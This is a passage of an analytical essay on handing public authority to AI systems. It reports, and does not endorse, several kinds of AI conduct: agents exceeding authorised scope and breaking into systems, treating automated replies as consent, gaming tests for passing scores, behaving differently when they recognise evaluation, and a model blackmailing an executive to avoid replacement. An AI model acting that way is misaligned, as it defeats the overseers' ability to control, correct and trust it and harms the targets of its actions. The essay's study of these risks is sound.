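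Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Italian news article *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, from Punto Informatico, links the decision to the risk that existing protections won't be enough for future models. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said had stricter safeguards.

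### What this means for a system with public authority

Public authority always has limits. A budget office may divide the money it receives, but it can't take money from the pension fund to repair roads. The economists' case for delegating within a cap depends on the agent staying under the cap, and the calculation that made a veto valuable depends on the AI being unable to get round it. The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions for any system that can act on a computer network. Some agents broke limits that they had correctly described in their own reasoning. A city that gives an AI a capped fund would therefore need a bank that refuses any payment over the cap, because an instruction to the AI might not be enough.

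Astra's requests for permission are relevant to the veto because they made it appear that a person had consented when no person had considered them. Such requests also make a system look safer than one that acts without asking. If a mayor's office approved routine requests automatically, its files would likewise show that the mayor had agreed to them, even if the mayor had never considered them.

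But these agents were doing work very different from governing. The testers had asked them to attack software, often with safeguards off, and some agents had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. A system that drafts budgets has less reason to break into anything. The agents at OpenAI also went too far in order to get a passing score, which is different from seeking power. And the incidents provide very little evidence about political judgment, since an AI could stay within its authority and still make a bad decision, such as closing the wrong library.

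These incidents do bear on how much risk comes before the last step from advice to authority. OpenAI's agents had no authority to decide anything outside their tests, yet they attacked another company. This supports the view that a system can do serious harm without formal authority, at least if it can run programs on a network. Governments are exposed in the same way. Help Net Security reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. This is the danger of trust-handoff, and a council's vote on the budget does not protect against it.

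Giving the system authority would still add a risk of its own. People who discover an intrusion know that something is wrong because the intruder has no right to be there. If the same system had the right to move money and open files, a harmful action would look like an ordinary instruction. Staff would have to judge whether the instruction was a good one, which is much harder than noticing an intrusion.

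### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra results, and it could bias them in either direction. A model might attack a target because it has worked out that the target isn't real, or behave well because it knows somebody is watching. In another experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

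Passing a test can be much weaker evidence that a system is safe if bad systems can recognise the test. Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance that a city's system is bad, and that a test catches 60 per cent of bad systems and passes every good one. A system that passes still has about a 4 per cent chance of being bad. If bad systems recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 30 per cent of them, and the chance after a pass is about 7 per cent, so the test has removed less than a third of the city's original doubt.

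Results also depend on the test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, as quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI's test ranked the two models the other way round. Both results may be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI judged from its alignment evaluations as a whole that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A government that had seen only one set of results would have been confident about which model was safer, but its choice would have depended on whose results it read.

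Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the evidence that models notice when they are being evaluated. AISI says that knowing about past incidents helped it design its test, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

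A test can miss rare failures even if no model can recognise it as a test. If a system makes a disastrous choice once in a hundred decisions, a test of fifty decisions has a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 decisions without a failure. They can run that many simulated hacking tasks in a week, but they cannot collect that many real budget decisions from a city, which adopts one budget a year.

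Tests also have lower stakes than governing. No tester will give an AI system control of a real treasury or army. A system with unwelcome aims would have the most to gain from acting on them when it had such control, and a test with play money doesn't reproduce that incentive.

Unlike a hacking test, a policy choice has no answer key, so any score for wise policy would measure agreement with whoever did the scoring. Koster and colleagues avoided this problem by counting votes, which works if the aim is to do what people want. Counting votes doesn't work for someone like Bentham's Bulldog, who wants to hand decisions to AI partly because people vote for the wrong things.

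Tests also become obsolete. AISI experts had planned to use their most advanced cyber test for several months, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. A test of character may become obsolete just as quickly, and a city's findings about one version of its system would be out of date when the supplier replaced it.

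### Tests proposed before a handover

The handover essay by Bentham's Bulldog suggests evidence for several of its six conditions. The last column of the table covers what a government could do with 2026 methods.

| Condition | What would show it | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI behaves well in important situations where it could misbehave, or researchers can read its motives from its internal workings | Partly: testers can create such situations, but the AI may recognise them |
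| Philosophical aptitude | Professional philosophers rate it above the best humans, or it does well on philosophy benchmarks | Yes, although philosophers disagree about the answers |
| No lock-in | It changes its values in response to new evidence and doesn't try to make its present ones permanent | In conversation, but not over decades |
| Coherence | Its preferences stay stable and change only for good reasons | Yes, by asking the same questions in different forms, months apart |
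| Intelligence | It is capable enough for the particular decisions it will make | Yes, where people can check the results |
| Testing | It makes good low-stakes decisions, for example in running a company, and then advises on high-stakes ones for a period | Yes |

Bentham's Bulldog writes that current systems fail the coherence condition. Even a system that passed each test separately could be a poor choice, because two of the conditions are in tension. The AI must revise its values in response to good arguments but not bad ones, so the testers need to know which arguments are good. A contractor could also persuade a system that is open to moral argument by preparing a moral case for his bridge.

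The testing condition is the easiest for a government to apply, but it depends on a system's behavior at low stakes predicting its behavior at high stakes. Payne's results give reason to doubt that it does, since Claude's signals were most reliable when the stakes were low.

The same difficulty arises in the Redwood Research essay on deferring to AIs, which proposes handing over work that is too open-ended for people to check. Under its plan, developers first rule out whatever could make tests of behaviour badly misleading. The AI might be scheming and behave well only to pass, or it might act differently because a test is obvious. Someone might also have tampered with its training data, or might plan to take control of it with a malicious message after the tests. Developers then build tests of behaviour, which have to show that good conduct on tasks people can check carries over to tasks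 they can't. Finally, they use the results to improve the AI, taking care not to train it merely to pass.

Much of the difficulty is in the first stage, which the essay mostly assumes somebody else has completed. In its account, developers also start improving their systems against the tests before they have ruled out scheming. This is probably worth doing, because the system may not be scheming and some of the improvements may carry over. But if it is scheming, each round could improve its test results without making it safer.

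The essay aims for a system whose judgment matches that of the best human experts and continues to match it through the equivalent of decades of work. Those experts disagree strongly about AI risk, so matching them doesn't identify one right answer. Greenblatt guesses that this level would still be enough, because evidence would settle many of the disagreements and the AIs could pursue several strategies at once. That is plausible for AI safety research, but evidence does less to settle a dispute about how much a library is worth.

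People could also ask other AIs whether a system is safe. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments developers could use in a safety case into four kinds. Developers could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that their controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The last argument, called deference, is for a time when AIs judge such questions better than people do, and developers would need a separate argument for believing the advisers.

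The Hugging Face investigation shows how soon people need AI advisers. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only a few days, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One AI reviewer described an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the same act, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was. The investigators found no specific evidence that either AI had played down the deception on purpose.

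A city could start with a trial that gives the AI no authority. Each year the system would write the budget it would adopt, and the city would seal it until after the council votes. Auditors would later compare the AI's budget with the council's, looking at the forecasts that turned out wrong and the choices that residents came to regret. This would reveal differences in priorities that don't appear in a record of approved recommendations. It wouldn't show how the system behaves when its choices take effect. To learn that, the city would have to give the system control of something small, such as a capped road-repair fund with an auditor checking every payment, and treat a good result as a reason to try a slightly larger fund.

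## Governments that let software decide

Governments let software make small decisions long before an AI could have run a road-repair fund. In the best-documented cases, the programs applied a fixed rule or added up a score to decide who owed money or who had committed fraud. These were administrative decisions, so we can't infer from them how an AI would set a society's direction. But they were applied to hundreds of thousands of people, and officials later reviewed many of them and counted the mistakes.

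### Debts by arithmetic in Australia

In July 2015 Australia began a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover overpayments from welfare recipients. It covered payments from as far back as 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the public inquiry. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office had their yearly income. The technology magazine Information Age explains that the software divided the yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the two differed, it raised a debt.

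Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The software would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight and wrongly count A$13,000 as unreported income. The method works only for people whose income never changes, but people on welfare often move in and out of work.

Information Age reports that 526,000 people received notices. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

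Accounts differ on how much human review the scheme involved. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says it relied solely on data matching, without human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without a proper check because managers had set volume targets. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the scheme. People who received a notice had no way to tell whether anyone had read it.

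Robodebt was a simple program, and ministers and senior officials had full authority to stop it at any time. They left it running for almost three years after its fault was public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. The government then settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. A later government's statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accuses its predecessors of ignoring repeated warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts. The accusation comes from a political rival, but the Commission's dates support it.

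### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to detect fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. In most cases, the system also determined that fraud had occurred and set the penalty without human involvement. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data-import fault that often caused the system to accuse people based on incomplete information.

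The accused had 30 days to object, and the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016), a radio network, reported that many people never received a notice, and that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. The appeals process therefore corrected errors well for those who used it, but only about 7 in 100 cases reached a judge. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, while 62,784 went unchallenged.

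The state later reviewed the unchallenged cases. A first, partial review of 22,427 automated decisions found an error rate of 93 per cent, as the Associated Press (2017) reported, and people still quote that figure. The complete results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They separate the cases by whether a person had been involved:

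| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of how much human review helped in a real government. It suggests that investigators helped a good deal, although nobody assigned the cases at random, so those that went to investigators may have been different to begin with. The state still reversed nearly half of the findings that an investigator had handled.

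An earlier update, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains many of those errors. In 72 per cent of the reversed cases that involved staff, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Averaging was agency practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who followed that practice would have repeated the computer's mistake, so a human check can catch a program's errors only if the person is free to question the rule behind them.

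The agency says that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. So the computer often detected a real overpayment and wrongly labeled it fraud. Two mismatched records can't show what a person intended, which a clerk could at least have asked about.

Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, but the agency was still arranging more than $20.8 million in refunds in 2017. Victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

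### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials stayed in the process, but the result was no better. The tax service paid parents a childcare allowance and could demand it back if it found a mistake. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and officials investigated those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and that the officials were not told why the model had picked a case.

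The software only chose whom to investigate. Officials then applied the law so strictly that a missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its whole allowance for the year, often many thousands of euros. They also treated many parents as fraudsters without evidence. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax service's treatment of one group of parents, but officials kept reclaiming allowances this harshly for about two more years. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. That number isn't an error rate for the software, because much of the harm came from what officials did after the software had selected a case.

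The affair is therefore weak evidence that removing people from a decision causes harm, and much better evidence that keeping them involved may not prevent it. The officials could have closed any case the model flagged as suspicious, but the model's output didn't include a reason, and their superiors and the courts long supported the strict reading of the law.

### Automation that worked

These three cases make automation look worse than it is, because governments hold inquiries into failures, while a program that pays the right people on time attracts no attention. Norway, for example, pays child benefit automatically for most children born there. Its tax authority sends people a completed tax return, which counts as filed if they do nothing. In 2020 Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, personal income tax and learner's permits. It found that automation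 had made the work more efficient and the decisions more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to check whether the decisions were right.

Norway's tax return is on the "action unless vetoed" rung of the ladder, but the taxpayer holds the veto. She knows how much she earned and has good reason to object if the figure is too high. A Robodebt notice also took effect unless its recipient objected, so the two systems differed mostly in how accurate the initial figure was. Norwegian employers report wages directly to the tax authority, so most returns are right before anyone reads them. Robodebt estimated fortnightly incomes for which it had no data, and people then had to disprove the estimates, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

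The kind of decision matters too. A city could reasonably automate the payment of a benefit for a new child, because eligibility follows from the birth register and a mistaken payment does little harm. It could also reasonably keep fraud decisions for people, even if the same software handled both, because fraud depends on what somebody intended and a wrong finding can ruin a family.

### What carries over to current AI

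A modern language model probably wouldn't make Robodebt's mistake if it had access to the whole case. It could process a letter explaining that a job ended in March, detect that averaging made no sense, and request a payslip. The old systems failed partly because they were so simple, so an argument against AI based only on their error rates would be out of date.

Some of the other causes had little to do with how capable the software was. A clerk who misunderstands a rule gets a few hundred files wrong, and her colleagues may notice that her results differ from theirs. A program applies the same mistake to everybody, so there are no differing results to notice. An AI that handled every benefit claim in a country would have this weakness however capable it was. Officials would still have reason to keep a program that brings in money and to doubt people who complain about it.

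A capable system would in one way be harder to stop than Robodebt, because its errors would be harder to prove. Robodebt's rule was simple enough that anyone with a calculator could show it was wrong. The Royal Commission recommended that departments publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them (IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*), which would have exposed the averaging at once. A language model has no such list of rules to publish, so a critic would have to collect many individual decisions to show a pattern. Robodebt still ran for almost three years under heavy public criticism, and subtler errors could go uncorrected for longer.

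These programs show how long governments take to correct ordinary errors, and a badly aligned system would benefit from the same delay. They offer no evidence about a system that pursues something its makers did not intend, because none of them had aims of its own.

### VioGén and the 95 per cent

Spain has kept a person involved in a decision where a mistake can be fatal. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form on a system called VioGén. The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, such as threats or signs of jealousy, and the officer marked each as present or absent. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines what protection the police must provide, which includes emergency numbers and occasional phone calls at the low level and a permanent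 guard at the extreme level. By January 2026 the police had made more than eight million of these assessments, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026).

Officers can change the level but reportedly accept it 95 per cent of the time, a figure that critics of automation often use. The EDPS brief attributes it to an external audit of VioGén, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). But Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to VioGén's data and took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. At one point the audit also restates it as 95 per cent of officers leaving the score alone, which is a different claim from 95 per cent of cases.

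VioGén's developers cite the same work. Their book, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, gives the officers' agreement as "of the order of 95%" in a passage stressing that the estimate of risk doesn't rest on a machine alone. Both camps therefore rely on the same figure, which dates from 2014 or earlier. Since then the ministry has replaced the form at least twice and moved the system to a new version, VioGén 2. The figure may still be about right, but its appearance in two publications does not confirm it.

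Even an up-to-date agreement rate of 95 per cent could reflect either good or poor checking by officers. Suppose officers see 1,000 scores and change 50 of them, which gives that rate. If 50 scores were wrong and the officers changed exactly those, the tool is good and the officers are excellent judges. But if 200 scores were wrong and only 40 of the 50 changes corrected an error, the officers missed four errors out of five. The two cases differ in the share of wrong scores that officers correct, which also determined the value of a veto in the formal models.

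The rules for changing a score make the figure even harder to interpret. According to Eticas, officers can only raise the level. The developers' book, which describes an earlier version of the form, says that officers who disagree may assign whatever level they think is right but must give reasons. If Eticas is correct about the later version, an officer who thinks a score is too high cannot record that, and the case is counted as agreement.

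Officers also exercise judgment before they see any score. An officer decides whether jealousy was extreme enough to mark as present, and her answers produce the level she is then asked to confirm. Some of the 95 per cent may therefore be officers agreeing with their own earlier judgments. This makes VioGén a less clear case of people obeying a machine than its critics suggest.

Other evidence suggests that officials sometimes accept the software's decision without judging the case themselves. Eticas cites a 2020 study which found that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. If they had agreed because the score was right, a heavier workload should have made no difference. The EDPS describes a worse case in Poland, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers at job centres had the authority to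 change a person's group, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. A high rate of agreement there would have reflected this pressure rather than the advisers' own judgement.

Whether VioGén's scores are good enough is also disputed. Eticas found that 71 women murdered by partners or former partners between 2003 and 2021 had reported abuse, and that those recorded in VioGén had been given risk levels of "negligible" or "medium", according to a news report reposted by Alliance for HOPE. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads research on gender violence at the interior ministry, dismissed the audit because Eticas hadn't used VioGén's data. But the ministry had not given Eticas that data, and, according to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database, Spain has released no comprehensive figures on how well the system works. The murders alone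 can't show whether the scores are good enough, because they leave out the women whom a correct score protected.

Protection makes it hard to test the scores fairly. If a high score leads to a police guard and no attack follows, the score may have been wrong or the guard may have worked. A better test would have a second officer judge a sample of cases without seeing the score, then compare repeat violence among women at the same level of protection. Another method comes from airport security, where, according to the EDPS, scanners sometimes show an operator a fictional weapon in a passenger's bag, then tell her whether she caught it. Police trainers could put invented cases with deliberately wrong scores into officers' exercises and count how many of those scores the officers correct.

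The designers of VioGén set the boundaries between risk levels, and officers cannot review those boundaries case by case. Eticas reports that the designers used three criteria: few dangerous cases should fall into the lowest level, most serious cases should be at medium or above, and the number of cases at each level should suit the resources available for protection. In 2021, about 87 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels. Because the boundaries depend partly on resources, an officer who accepts a score of "low" is also accepting a policy decision about how much protection the state can fund, presented as a measurement of risk.

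The system's role did not change in 2026. A research centre in Elche was testing whether AI methods could improve the scores, and its director told El Español (2026), in *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, that the ministry had set a "red line" against letting an algorithm decide alone. That rule protects the officer's formal authority but does not show how often she uses it. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* that Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days in November to disclose the technical faults in both versions. A new form was nearly ready in December, but Borraz (2026) writes in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the next government will have to introduce it.

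### Ministers, directors and drafters

Since 2025, several governments have given AI systems a title or a formal role in their work. The table lists the terms of each role as the government announced them or journalists reported them.

| System | Date | What it may do | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, a "minister" in Albania | September 2025 | Take over the award of public contracts in stages | The prime minister |
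| SKAI, at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna | October 2025 | Cast a vote on the board of directors | The board |
| National AI System, United Arab Emirates | Announced June 2025, to start January 2026 | Advise the cabinet and the boards of federal bodies and state companies | Ministers and directors |
| Google's Gemini, at the US Department of Transportation | January 2026 | Draft regulations | The officials who sign them |

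Diella has the grandest title, that of virtual minister. It began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on Albania's website for public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet and promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. The president's decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the title gave the software no legal authority.

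The promise about tenders is more serious than the title. If Diella chose the winning bid and the contract followed without an official's decision, Albania would have taken the last step from advice to authority for a large part of its public spending. Whether that reduced corruption would depend on who controlled the system, since anyone who could change how it scores bids could steer a contract without bribing a committee. The state agency that built Diella also runs tenders of its own, and in December 2025 prosecutors were investigating its director over alleged bid-rigging. The allegation doesn't concern Diella, but it bears on Norbert Wiener's old fear that some group would use a governing machine to increase its control over everyone else.

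SKAI comes closer to formal authority, because the fund described it as a voting member of the board. One vote can't pass anything by itself, but it can break a tie. If eight human directors sat beside it and split four against four, SKAI would decide. That would happen about 27 per cent of the time if the directors voted by tossing coins, and far less often on a real board, whose members usually agree. The vote would therefore change the outcome only occasionally, on some of the most contested decisions. A board that wanted only the system's analysis could hear its opinion without giving it a vote.

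The Emirati system has no vote. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, announced that it would join the cabinet as an advisory member, analysing decisions and giving technical advice. Its reach may matter more than its lack of a vote, because the plan puts the same system in the cabinet, in a ministerial council below it and on the boards of the bodies that carry out the cabinet's policy. Carl Shulman's case for AI advice relied on rival advisers who could expose one another's errors. Under the Emirati plan, one adviser, with the same blind spots each time, could assess a proposal at all three levels of government.

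In the United States, the software has no official title. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini to draft federal regulations, including safety rules. The department aimed to have a draft ready for White House review within 30 days, and its top lawyer told staff the rules needn't be perfect: "We want good enough." Six months earlier, the Washington Post had described a plan by DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, to use an AI tool to select about half of roughly 200,000 federal rules for removal.

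On the ladder of roles, this is only a recommendation. The draft can't become law unless officials approve it. The public can normally comment first, and the department has to defend the rule if somebody sues. But a regulation can run to hundreds of pages, and whoever writes it settles many points that a busy reviewer won't reopen, such as an exemption for small operators or the date by which an airline must replace a part. A 30-day target also puts the reviewers in a position like that of the Robodebt staff, whose managers counted notices but not mistakes.

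Gemini could therefore gain more real authority by drafting rules unannounced than Diella has as a cabinet member. The department could check this by keeping each AI draft and comparing it with the rule that officials sign. If they change only the punctuation, that would raise the same doubt as VioGén's 95 per cent.

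## Whether authority given to AI can be taken back

A city that regrets letting its AI system set the budget could vote to take the decision back, but critics of giving AI such authority doubt that it would manage to. This is their strongest objection, because a mistake is much less dangerous if people can correct it.

Revoking authority is harder than refusing advice because the system now stays in charge unless the council acts. Removing it takes a majority and perhaps a new charter, so a divided council leaves it in place. Revocation also doesn't undo earlier decisions. The council regains control of next year's budget, but it doesn't get back the library building that the system sold last year. And the legal right to revoke is of little use unless someone can still do the system's work.

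### Loss of skill

The most discussed evidence that people lose a skill when AI helps them comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, when they used AI for only some patients, the rate without it was 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

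Zhou, a gastroenterologist, points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suspects that workload was the cause. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

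The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, that a fall in rates in several centres and among most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. They added that rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. This second point is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a lower one even when behaviour hasn't changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations in the first phase and 30.0 per cent in the last. Three of the six experienced doctors got better and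 three got worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is removed. Their trial could have missed a modest loss, since three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later results among doctors who had trained with it, although they studied only six doctors.

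*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. So there is little medical evidence that skills decay, and the Norwegian results suggest that people can recover them.

The evidence also comes from doctors who received advice from AI but still performed every examination themselves, whereas officials who hand over the budget would stop writing budgets. Staff turnover would then erode the skill even if nobody forgot anything. If a tenth of a finance department leaves each year and the newcomers never write a budget, fewer than half the staff will have written one after seven years, and about an eighth after twenty.

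### Cuts, rivals and speed

A government can lose the skill much faster by closing the office that had it. Once the AI works well, a department that could replace it looks like waste. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the cuts to start even earlier, because companies and individuals stop investing in abilities they think machines will soon have.

When Britain left the European Union, it took back a power it no longer had the staff to use. It had handed its trade policy to the European institutions when it joined in 1973, and by the time it voted to leave in 2016 it had very few experienced trade negotiators. It set up a new department, hired a former New Zealand diplomat as its chief negotiating adviser and left the single market at the start of 2021, four and a half years after the vote. Britain regained control of its trade policy, slowly and at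 great expense, partly because it could hire from countries that still had experienced negotiators. A city trying to take its budget back from AI would not have that option if its neighbours had all handed over their budgets too.

Competition could make a government hesitate to take back authority from AI even if it were willing to. The AI researcher John Schulman argues in a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, that companies run by AI might operate much faster than companies run by people, which creates a strong incentive to give AI more decisions even if it does what its makers intend. *The last era of human mistakes* predicts that those who ignore AI advice will lose power to those who take it, but a government can take the advice and still keep its veto. It then falls behind only by as much as the veto slows its decisions or makes them worse. That disadvantage could be decisive in a war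 but hardly matters for a city's yearly budget.

An AI system can also act so quickly that the harm is done before anyone revokes its authority. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Markets have partly solved this problem with automatic stops. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the exchange's systems halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and US regulators found that prices steadied when trading resumed. But an automatic stop needs a clear signal, such as a falling price, and a city has no comparable signal that it is closing the wrong clinics. The greater danger with such decisions is that the system makes too many of them for anyone to follow.

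### Influence over the people who could remove it

An AI might also persuade, reward or threaten the people who can revoke its authority. The persuasion experiments described earlier show that current systems can argue better than skilled humans. Anthropic tested threats in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Models managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The scenario deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office. But the test does show that a model can work out how to threaten someone without being instructed to.

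A system can also become hard to remove because people want to keep it, even if it does nothing to prevent its removal. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026. An AI that set budgets would similarly gain supporters among the contractors it paid and the residents whose clinic it had kept open.

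People may react to a governing AI with attachment, but also with reactance, the tendency to resist when they feel that something is limiting their freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sociological critique of AI forecasts, lists both. Some residents would defend the system, while others would want it gone because it had become so hard to avoid.

### Gradual disempowerment

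Kulveit and colleagues combine several of these pressures into one argument that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI trying to seize it. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
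3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a loss of influence over one weakens people's hold on the rest.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

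The argument about states matters most to whether authority can be taken back. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would not need its citizens for any of this. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore listen less to their citizens. Norway is a reason for caution about the comparison. It has large oil revenues but remains a strong democracy, probably because its democratic institutions existed before the oil was found.

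"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" because remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people depend on it more and have less to bargain with.

None of the six steps requires a parliament to give AI a formal right to decide. Politicians could go on voting while AI systems wrote the laws and explained to them what the laws meant. This supports the view that much of the danger comes before the last step. It also explains how a legal right to take back AI's authority could still exist but be useless, since citizens who want a decision back need some way to make the government listen.

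*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes in reply, disputes the economic part. It argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and land, and governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent. It also questions why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost control themselves, if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. It considers it more likely that a few people would end up holding power. It guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Ordinary citizens could not take decisions back in either case.

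A second objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with AI to help them. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answered a similar point by saying that even AIs that faithfully represent people may fail to solve collective problems. If several small states in an arms race all had AI diplomats, the diplomats might stop the race, or they might each rush to make threats they could not withdraw. The author was unsure which would happen, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

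Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. But Jedlička also counts lock-in among the forces that shape a technology's future. His criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

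### Central banks

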